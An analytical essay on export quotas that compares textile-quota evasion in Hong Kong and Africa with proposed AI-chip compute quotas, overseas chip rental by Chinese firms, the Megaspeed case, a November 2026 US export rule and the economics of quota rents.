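Even before the change, some Hong Kong companies were accused of making clothes in China and certifying them as Hong Kong products once China's quota had run out, according to *HONG KONG* (Bouch, 1993), an internal British Foreign Office memo. The American commerce secretary, Barbara Franklin, had raised the problem with Hong Kong's governor, who promised more enforcement. A British trade official told Bouch that Hong Kong's customs authorities knew about the practice and were trying to stop it.

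The memo is weak evidence of how common this was. Most of the allegations came from textile trade associations, whose members presumably competed with the accused firms. Bouch gives no volumes or specific cases, though the trade official offered to look for some.

Bouch summarises the international rule as the country of final manufacture or assembly, but the United States still used the cutting test in 1993. Under American rules, a shirt sewn in China could have been a lawful Hong Kong product if it had been cut in Hong Kong. Someone who saw a Hong Kong company's shirts coming off a Chinese production line would also have needed to know where they were cut to know that the certificate was false. Some of the accusations may have been about legal trade, but others probably were not, given the false certificates found in Europe in the late 1970s and the evidence American negotiators said they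 had in 1990.

### Nearly finished clothes in African factories

The origin rule for several African countries was so loose that firms hardly needed to break it, whereas in Hong Kong the question was whether firms had broken the rule. The African Growth and Opportunity Act, an American law in force from October 2000, let eligible African countries sell clothes to the United States without tariffs or quotas. The poorer countries could use cloth from anywhere, as long as the clothes were assembled in an eligible country. South Africa and Mauritius faced stricter rules for most of the period.

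Clothing exports from Africa to the United States rose quickly after 2001 and fell after the textile quotas ended in 2005. Rotunno, Vézina and Wang (2013), in *The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports*, argue that many of these clothes were really Chinese, and arrived in Africa needing only some finishing work. They cite earlier surveys that point the same way. In Kenya's export zone, for example, 80% of the 34 garment plants had Asian owners. (Many of the investors in Africa were Taiwanese, so "Chinese-owned" is a loose description.)

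To test the idea, they collected data for 1996 to 2008 on every type of clothing the Act covered. For each African country, product and year, they compared Chinese exports to that country with American imports from it. If Chinese jackets were passing through Kenya, America should have imported more jackets from Kenya in years when Kenya imported more from China.

The two flows might also rise together for innocent reasons, such as Kenyans getting richer and Kenyan factories getting better. So Rotunno and colleagues looked at whether the link was stronger where firms had a reason to use the route. This should be so for products where China had filled its American quota, and in countries that could use foreign cloth. In simplified form:

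log(US imports from the African country) = link × log(Chinese exports to that country) + other factors

They let the link vary with the quota fill rate and with the origin rule. Their coefficients imply these values:

| | China had no quota, or had used none of it | China had filled its quota |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign cloth not allowed under the Act | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| Foreign cloth allowed | 0.010 | 0.078 |

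Only the last figure is large enough to matter much. It means a doubling of Chinese shipments went with a rise of about 6% in exports to the United States. The same test showed no such pattern when exports from India, Turkey, South Korea and three European countries were used instead of China's. The European Union insisted on stricter origin rules, and its clothing imports from these African countries did not take off in 2001.

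Rotunno and colleagues then estimated how much smaller clothing exports to the United States would have been with strict origin rules and no quotas on China. The reduction is 64% for Botswana, 45% for Kenya, 35% for Madagascar and 23% for Lesotho, but only 4% for Mauritius and 2% for South Africa. The paper's abstract puts direct transshipment at "around half" of exports, which seems too high. Weighting the twelve countries by their exports gives about 28%, mainly because Lesotho was the largest exporter and had a fairly low share.

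Even the 28% figure is quite uncertain, and Rotunno and colleagues call their figures back-of-the-envelope calculations. About 95% of the American import figures in the data are zero, since most of these countries never exported most of these products. When they drop the cases where both flows were zero, the contrast between the groups remains, but the link in the most suspicious group falls from 0.078 to roughly zero. Dropping those cases mechanically lowers every link, so this result doesn't refute the argument, but it does make the exact shares hard to trust. Some of the 28% may also have been ordinary African production that the two policies encouraged.

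The evidence on how finished the clothes were when they reached Africa is also indirect. Rotunno and colleagues used an American table of industrial inputs to estimate how much cloth the African factories should have needed, and found that Chinese cloth exports to Africa did not rise with that need. They conclude that nearly complete clothes were arriving instead. But the factories could have bought cloth elsewhere. A survey cited in the paper found that Kenyan manufacturers got theirs from parent companies in Pakistan, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Sri Lanka as well as China.

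Much of this trade was probably legal. A garment assembled in Lesotho was a product of Lesotho, however little the workers there added and whoever owned the factory. It was fraud if the garment arrived complete and somebody forged a certificate. American inspectors visited factories in seven African countries in 2002, including a quarter of those in Swaziland and Botswana, but Rotunno and colleagues found no report of whether the inspectors had caught anyone.

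### Tests of nationality for computing power

Textile rules assign a product to the country where it was made, so they are not much help with chips. Under them, nearly every leading AI chip would count against Taiwan. A compute quota is about who gets the chips, and several countries may have a claim to the same chip.

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese AI developer's subsidiary in Singapore rents 10,000 H100s for three months to train a model. The chips belong to an independent Malaysian company and sit in an Indonesian data centre that an American cloud company runs. After training, the subsidiary sends the model to Beijing.

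| Test | Whose quota the chips use | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip sits | Indonesia | Rent chips in another country |
| Who owns it | Malaysia | Buy through a company registered elsewhere |
| Where the owner's ultimate parent is based | Malaysia | Hide the real owner behind a nominee |
| Who operates it | United States | Hire a different operator |
| Who uses it | Singapore | Set up a subsidiary abroad |
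| Where the user's ultimate parent is based | China | Use an apparently independent customer |
| Where the trained model goes | China | Keep the model abroad and use it over the internet |

So the same 10,000 chips could count against any of five countries, or against none if governments chose different tests. If Indonesia counted only chips that Indonesian companies own, and Malaysia counted only chips inside Malaysia, neither would count these. If the two countries swapped tests, both would count them.

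Location is the easiest criterion to check, since a chip crosses a border and then stays in a building. The country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule also started from location. But it is the weakest indicator of who trains a model, since developers can rent chips abroad.

The choice between counting by location and counting by operator would make a big difference. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, while Chinese companies operated about 5% by value. Counting by operator would therefore move roughly half of this capacity, and possibly more, from the host countries' quotas to the American one.

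These figures are rough because investment is only a proxy for computing power, the data end in 2024, and no operator could be identified for 36% of the value. "Operator" is also ambiguous, because Richardson and colleagues include both companies that run the data centre and companies that sell cloud services from it, and these may be different companies in different countries.

A test based on users is also difficult to apply because users change. The Singapore subsidiary had its 10,000 chips for a quarter of a year, so an official might count 2,500 chip-years against Singapore, or 10,000 chips until the contract ended. Either way, the quota would no longer be a limit on shipments. Somebody would have to record who was using each data centre, and the company best placed to do that is usually the one the customer pays.

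The last test, where the model goes, comes closest to what a government worried about a rival's AI would care about. It is also nearly unenforceable as a way of counting, because a model is a file and is easy to copy. A published model would go to every country at once. American officials have instead used something like this test as a threat. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports a warning from BIS about training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model for a Chinese company could end up on a US trade blacklist even if it had broken no export rule.

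Testing the user's ultimate parent is probably the best compromise for a government that mainly wants to limit one rival. It catches ordinary foreign subsidiaries, which every test higher up the table misses. But the government has to know who really controls a company, and companies that want to hide this can make it very difficult to find out.

### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

The United States already applies a version of the parent test to buyers, although for about a year it was somewhat unclear whether the government was enforcing it. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose own or ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The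 requirement applies wherever the company itself is located.

The requirement dates from November 2023. For the most advanced chips, the Diffusion Rule moved it into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters had reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied. BIS said it had remained in force throughout.

Some people in the government seem to have disagreed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an anonymous memo that circulated in Washington two days before the guidance and warned that Chinese companies could now buy the best chips freely through foreign subsidiaries. It also cites a Bloomberg report that officials were arguing privately about whether they had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and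 Singapore. Tech Times says the gap lasted about 18 months, but only a little over 12 months passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance.

If BIS is right, anyone who sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence in those twelve months broke the law and could face penalties. Buyers that are "bona fide" data-centre operators and otherwise follow the rules may keep using their chips until BIS tells them otherwise, but the guidance does not define "bona fide". A quota based on ultimate parents would have to count those chips against China, even though they are in Malaysia or Singapore and BIS allows their use.

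In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covers servers and other products containing the chips. The newer rules also take account of where a company is headquartered. The H200 rule in the Federal Register includes a presumption of refusal for buyers outside China whose parent company is based there. The rule of 19 November 2026 also covers data centre users. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), it limits companies headquartered in China and the other restricted countries to using 12 million TPP of covered chips per data centre, or about 760 H100e, unless the Bureau approves more.

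### Megaspeed's chips

The invented case above resembles a real one. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company named in the Supermicro charges, has a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Crypto News Navigator, repeating figures from Bloomberg, reports that Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba at many of its sites. Megaspeed's chips would count against Malaysia and Indonesia if chips were counted by location, but many of them would count against China if they were counted by user.

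Customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, including about 136,000 chips. If those chips were on average at least as fast as H100s, they would have more than filled the combined Diffusion Rule quotas of Malaysia and Indonesia. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia staff who visited the company's data centres saw only a few thousand of them. According to Epoch AI, the same reporting suggests that the Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported.

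The missing chips may have gone to China, but some may have been in storage, in data centres that Nvidia did not visit, or with customers who had bought them legally. American officials had found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to an October 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. The gap between the number of chips bought and the number located is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not an estimate of how many were smuggled.

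Megaspeed's ownership is also in dispute. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) traces the company through its business filings. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Swiftdata, another Singapore company with the same two Singaporean officers, now owns all of it. So on paper the parent is Singaporean, and the American requirement for Chinese-owned firms would not apply.

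There are several reasons to doubt that this is the whole story:

- The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Most of the first $2 billion of Nvidia products it bought came through the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions.
- Cotton's letter, which relies on press reports, says most of its executives were based in China.
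- C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which is a cautious phrase and falls well short of showing Chinese control.
- Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, in June 2024. The pledge was still active in November 2026. A lender with a claim on the equipment does not own it unless the borrower fails to meet its obligations, so an ownership test would normally ignore this.

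Even the role of one executive is unclear. Media reports cited by AsiaOne say Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, stepped down as managing director in late 2023. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang*, describes Huang as chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers when Singapore police began investigating in 2025. The police concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay this role, though they did not find enough evidence of an offence over the server declarations. A foreign official reviewing a licence application would probably have at least as much trouble as the police in the company's home country did.

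Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". In November 2026, Megaspeed repeated that its business was lawful and said that Huang had officially left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). The New York Times notes that renting computing power to Chinese customers was not necessarily illegal at the time.

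The American government still treats the matter as open. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal side, according to their joint statement (2026). Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, which seems somewhat inconsistent with its view that the claims were debunked. Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that date, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. A company that Nvidia refuses to sell to can still buy its chips through others.

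Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, and Malaysia is checking whether Speedmatrix sent chips abroad. The December 2026 charges in the Supermicro case have not yet gone to trial.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). A company on the list needs a licence to buy American technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that the same filing named six other entities, including Speedmatrix and Apex, and cited a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Officials also don't have to establish who owns Megaspeed, because the restriction applies to the company by name. But a new company under a different name would not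 be on the list until someone noticed it.

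## Renting computing power in another country

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed's ordinary business was building data centres across Southeast Asia and renting their computing power to Chinese technology companies. Those companies could use the chips without having them smuggled into China. Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed, however, concerns chips that may have gone to China.

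To train a model on rented chips abroad, a developer signs a contract with a data-centre company for a number of chips and a length of time, and the company gives it a login. The developer uploads its data and code, then starts and monitors the run from its own office, while local technicians replace broken hardware. The software saves a copy of the model at intervals, and the developer downloads the last one.

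Distance makes little difference to training a model, because nearly all the traffic during training passes between chips in the same building. The customer only has to send the data once and retrieve the finished model once. Even a model with a trillion parameters can be carried on one hard drive, or downloaded in about four and a half hours over a 1-gigabit connection.

A quota on the chips inside a country does not limit the computing power its developers rent abroad, because those chips never enter the country. The textile record is not much help here, because even a Hong Kong firm that sent cut cloth to China for sewing had to bring the finished shirts through American customs, where an officer could count them.

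Renting was also lawful under American export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia, or even in the United States.

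### Who rents, and where

The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their Chinese employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, probably around 2,400 chips. They planned to train a model there and take it home. Sending that much data over a reserved 1-gigabit line would take about a week, and an ordinary connection out of China could be far slower. The engineers carried no chips, and the rental was legal.

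*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several larger examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

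Tan also reports an argument, which seems overstated, that individual rentals are too small to matter because INF Tech's chips could adapt a frontier model but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. If the chips were B200s, they had about the computing power of 5,200 H100s. That is about a twentieth of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, but it could have repeated the main training run of DeepSeek V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in about three weeks. Tencent's 15,000 chips have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, and at 40% of their rated speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months.

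Chinese companies could also rent chips in the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but that most prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information in the United States.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents from them, and the companies do not publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 22 May 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100 equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million.

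King's upper bound on how much computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier developers use leaves 11 million. After a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers, King lowers the total available to rent to 9 million. Chinese companies could rent all of it only if every other customer in the world rented nothing, so this upper bound is of little use as an estimate of how much they rent.

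The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the real figure is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. The sum could be too low because many contracts never reach the press, or too high because a report may give the full size of a contract when only some of the chips are running.

King also cites a ChinaTalk simulation that estimates rentals at about 1 million H100e, and says this would add at least 80% to China's computing power. That percentage depends on what counts as China's own. ChinaTalk's total for China is about 2.7 million H100e, including rented chips. If 1 million of those are rented, they add about 60% to the other 1.7 million.

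ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the demand side, by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do, and got 2.8 million chips. Subtracting the chips China owns would, in principle, give the number it rents, but the total depends heavily on the share of chips working at any moment. ChinaTalk assumes 20%. At 30% the total falls to 1.9 million, and at 10% it rises to 5.6 million, so the uncertainty is several times larger than the number of rented chips.

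Even the lower bound is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, and about five times the 128,000 H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers need for training. ChinaTalk's figure relies on a lot of guesswork and uses DeepSeek V3 as a benchmark, so the need may well be higher by now. If these numbers are roughly right, Chinese companies could have done all their frontier training on rented chips and still had most of their rented capacity left for other things.

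### The rule of November 2026

By August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had drawn attention to the practice. On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve foreign capacity before the US government acted, though *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the report relied on three unnamed people.

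BIS issued its rule four days later, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule attaches a licence requirement to the chips and does not generally treat computing power as an export. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This applies worldwide.

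The word "transfer" matters most for data centres that already have their chips, because it includes a change of use. Suppose a Thai operator buys 5,000 chips for local customers and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer a year later. The operator needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

Sites that share work and data as a single system count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that do neither may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year or two. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal.

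The new licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil apply even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are monthly. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a country licence, but still seems to need a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Stan adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or have their companies blacklisted.

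### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold of about 760 H100s equals about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the limit, and Tencent's chips in Japan about 45 times.

The table gives rough times for one customer using 760 H100s continuously. The last three rows assume 40% of the rated speed.

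| Training run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2.788 million chip-hours, as reported) | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 year |
| 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's initial training limit | 10.5 years |
| The earlier example of 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 32 years |

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so the first row is approximate. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers understate their computing power and multiplies the DeepSeek figure by 1.5, which would raise it to seven and a half months.

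A company below the threshold can therefore adapt existing models, run experiments and train a model that would have been impressive at the end of 2024, but it can't train a frontier model at one site quickly enough to be useful.

### What customers can still do lawfully

The simplest option is to spread the rented chips across many data centres. Fifty unconnected sites, each just under the threshold, would give a Chinese company about 38,000 H100e, slightly more than Tencent's Japanese contract. This would work well for running finished models, because a small group of chips can answer each request independently. A single large training run would be harder, because the sites would have to exchange corrections constantly, and connecting them for that purpose might make them "linked" under the rule. Developers are working on training methods that need less communication, but it is unclear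 whether sites owned by fifty unrelated companies would count as linked if a customer used such a method to coordinate their chips.

It is a little unclear whether the threshold applies to each data centre or to each customer. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for computing power provided to "companies" in the restricted countries, which suggests one total for each data centre. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean a separate allowance for each customer. In that case, a single data centre could serve dozens of Chinese companies.

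Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan. A government might reasonably care less about these systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, than about frontier models, but both can run on the same chips. ChinaTalk guesses that China's recommendation systems need the equivalent of about 30,000 H100 chips. The exemption could therefore cover a lot of hardware even if customers used it honestly, and somebody would have to check that they ran only recommendation systems on it.

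Renting inside the United States may also remain possible. Tan, writing before the rule, noted that BIS had few tools to restrict this, because a sale of chips to a company operating in America is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives has passed, would close both routes by letting BIS control remote access directly. A rule that covers only foreign data centres could push some Chinese customers towards American ones, where the US government could at least observe them more easily.

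A Chinese developer can also train its models at home and rent computing power abroad only to run them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may do this. ChinaTalk doubts that all of China's chips are suitable for large training runs, which mostly use H800s and smuggled Blackwells. The rule may therefore make Chinese developers willing to pay more for smuggled chips.

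### What the provider has to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to investigate. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies are also expected to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers and their direct and indirect owners. But an operator that is deceived despite making reasonable checks may not have needed a licence.

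In a hypothetical case, a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 3,000 H100s from a Thai data centre. Its directors are Singaporean, its bank is in Singapore and it pays on time. If it is secretly acting for a developer in Beijing, the Thai operator may be unable to tell from the documents. Tan adds that customers can hide their location with virtual private networks and can divide a large job among several providers so that none of them sees its full size.

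The operator does know how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can usually see where connections come from. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what their customers run, partly for privacy, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability. A customer that keeps 30,000 chips busy for three months is probably training something large, and few customers in the world do this. The rule is therefore likely to work best against the biggest training runs, and much less well against a customer that wants 2,000 chips and has a convincing front company. But Megaspeed's disputed ownership suggests that an operator could check even a very large customer carefully and still not learn who was behind it.

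Enforcement should be easier because major cloud providers based in the United States have about 80% of the advanced computing power sold since 2022, according to King's figures. These companies have lawyers and compliance departments, and they could lose a great deal by breaking the rules.

### Objections to the rule

One complaint concerns how the government made the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, although BIS normally writes its own rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. The government also put the rule into force before taking public comments, which are due in January 2027. If the Commerce Department did not want the rule, it may not put much effort into enforcing it, though none of this makes the rule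 wrong.

Another objection is the cost. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, about ten times the value of Tencent's contract. The figure is second-hand and combines delays with cancellations. If it is roughly right, it is also evidence that the rule affects a large amount of business that might otherwise have gone ahead.

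Tan's article collects several objections to cloud controls in general. Operators in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. This seems unlikely soon, since China has few AI chips to spare for export, but it is more plausible over the life of a data centre. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

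Another argument is that open rental markets give the United States an advantage it can use only once. While Chinese developers depend on rented chips, Washington can cut them off in a crisis. If it cuts them off early, they have years to find replacements. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but only if the government would act quickly enough in a crisis, because developers keep any model they finish training before the cut-off.

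The United States might also lose intelligence. Its agencies can require US cloud companies to hand over information about foreign customers, and might learn something about Chinese AI from the rentals. Tan treats the value of this intelligence as an open question. It would be greatest for rentals from American companies and probably much smaller for rentals from a Malaysian operator with Chinese customers.

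Supporters reply that it makes little sense to forbid a sale but allow a rental that provides the same computing power. This is hard to dispute for training. At the time of King's article, licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, while the same customer could rent any number of faster Blackwells.

### Should a friendly country's rentals count?

The United States wrote the November rule for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. Applying the same idea to a quota on a friendly country is harder to justify, but ignoring rentals would leave a very large gap in the quota.

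Suppose Poland has the Diffusion Rule's quota of 49,900 H100e and has used half of it. A Polish developer then rents 100,000 H100s in Germany for 90 days. Whether this puts Poland over its quota depends on how the rental is counted. Under a quota based on location, none of these chips count against Poland, and the developer can train the same model as the American developer in the earlier example. If the rental counts against Poland at its peak, it is twice Poland's quota. If it counts as an average over the year, it adds about 24,700 chips, which keeps Poland just within its quota.

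If the chips were in India, and India also had a quota, the two governments could avoid double counting by counting the chips only against Poland's quota. But India would then have a strong incentive to fill its data centres with foreign customers.

Whether rentals should count against a quota depends mainly on the quota's purpose. If the aim is to prevent chip smuggling to China, Polish companies' rentals in Germany should probably not count, because a provider can close a customer's account in minutes, which is much easier than recovering 10,000 chips from a warehouse. The Diffusion Rule largely reflected this view. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) observed that countries with quotas could get round them by working with cloud companies that the US government had approved.

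If the aim is to limit who trains frontier models, large rentals have to count. But counting every rental would require cloud companies worldwide to report the ultimate parent of every Polish bank, hospital and university they served. A threshold like the one in the November rule would exempt nearly all of these customers. Sixty-six Polish customers just below it could together rent as much as Poland's whole quota, but they would find it very hard to combine their chips to train one model.

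The Diffusion Rule's separate limit on training runs is probably a better model for friendly countries, because it left developers free to rent chips for other work. Such a limit would be hard to apply, because providers would need to know roughly what their customers are doing, and they promise not to look. Poland's government would also have little reason to help, because it would be policing its own companies' lawful business in Germany to protect an American quota.

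## Quota rents: who profits from scarcity

When a quota holds back supply, the price inside the restricted market rises and somebody keeps the difference. Economists call this the quota rent:

quota rent = (price inside the restricted market − price outside it, including delivery) × quantity sold under the quota

"Rent" in this sense has nothing to do with renting chips. It is the extra profit that comes from scarcity alone.

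Suppose a Hong Kong factory will sell a shirt for $7, and shipping and the American tariff add $1. The quota allows 500,000 shirts a year, and American shops will pay $10 each for that many. The quota rent is the remaining $2 a shirt, or $1 million a year.

This money goes to whoever receives the licences, which may not be the factory, because nobody can ship a shirt without one. If the government gives licences free to last year's exporters, those firms gain $2 a shirt by using the licences or, where the law allows, selling them. In an auction, competing bidders should push the licence price close to $2, so the government gets most of the $1 million. If licences go to whoever applies first, the fastest applicants get the rent, but they may waste a lot of it on lawyers, early applications and orders for shirts they don't need yet. American shops pay about $10 a shirt under all three methods.

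Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, exporting governments issued the licences, so exporting countries could collect the quota rents. These rents made up for some of their lost sales, but probably not all. Trela and Whalley, in Hamilton's edited volume, estimate that developing countries would have gained about $8 billion a year if rich countries had dropped both the quotas and their tariffs on textiles and clothing.

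### Hong Kong licence prices

Hong Kong gave out most licences free, based on past shipments. A firm that used at least 95% of its licences kept the same allocation the next year, while a firm that used less got only what it had used. Firms could transfer licences to each other, permanently or for a year, but a firm that transferred half or more of its holding for a year risked a smaller allocation afterwards.

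These transfers gave economists a market price for the right to export. If a licence for a dozen shirts sold for $24, the American price of those shirts was presumably $24 above the cost of supplying them. Using 1980 licence prices, the economist Morkre put the rent on American clothing quotas at $218 million, or 23% of the value of clothing imports from Hong Kong. Licence prices were very volatile. The quotas were equivalent to a 9% tariff in 1981 and a 37% tariff in 1982, according to a similar calculation.

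Krishna, Erzan and Tan (1991), in *Rent Sharing in the Multi-Fibre Arrangement*, doubted that licence prices captured the whole rent. Suppose one American retail chain buys all the shirts in the example. A licence is valid for only one product and one country, so its holder has nowhere else to go, and the chain can refuse to pay more than $9. The licence is then worth $1, and the chain keeps the other $1. In their model:

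licence price = licence holder's bargaining strength (from 0 to 1) × gap between the two prices

They tested this on ten groups of clothing from 1981 to 1988. If licence holders received the whole rent, Hong Kong clothes should have cost as much as American ones once the licence, tariff and freight were included, so each extra dollar on the American price should have come with an extra dollar on the Hong Kong price. The actual increase was 53 cents, or 85 cents after allowing for lasting quality differences between the groups. They concluded that between 15% and 50% of the rent stayed in the United States. If so, Morkre's $218 million was only Hong Kong's share of a total rent of between about $256 million and $436 million.

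These percentages are uncertain. In some of the ten groups Hong Kong clothes were always cheaper than American ones, but in others they were always more expensive. The bargaining power of American buyers can't explain this pattern, so the clothes must have differed in other ways. The 85-cent estimate also has a standard error of 13 cents, so on its own it is not clearly different from a dollar. Big retailers still plausibly kept some of the rent, so licence prices are probably best read as a lower bound on it.

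For chips, the seller has most of the market power. Krishna and colleagues note that a single seller who can charge different prices in different countries will raise its price in the restricted market until the licence is worth nothing. In the earlier example of a quota of 60,000 chips, the price was $50,000 inside the country and $30,000 outside, so the rent was $1.2 billion. Importers would get this money if Nvidia kept charging $30,000, but Nvidia would get it if it raised its price to $50,000.

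Nvidia might not be able to take all of the quota rent, because AMD could offer to fill the same quota for less. Under the Diffusion Rule, the seller needed a purchase order from a particular buyer to apply for a licence, so neither could use the quota without the other. They would probably have split the rent, with shares that depended on how badly each needed the sale.

### Chinese licences and state-owned firms

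In Hong Kong, a firm with little use for a licence could transfer it to one that would pay more. China banned such transfers, so licences tended to stay with the firms the government chose, although a black market seems to have developed in the 1980s. The government's choices were partly political. *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform* (Khandelwal, Schott and Wei, 2013) cites earlier research showing that firms whose managers had army connections received licences in return for supporting the government. These firms received more licences after the army backed the government during the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

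Khandelwal and colleagues used customs records for individual Chinese exporters to measure what this cost. They studied 359 products that had a quota in some Western markets but not in others. Men's cotton pyjamas, for example, faced quotas in the United States and Canada but not in the European Union. Most other changes in the Chinese pyjama industry would have affected exports to all three, so any difference between the markets in 2005 was probably due to the end of the quotas.

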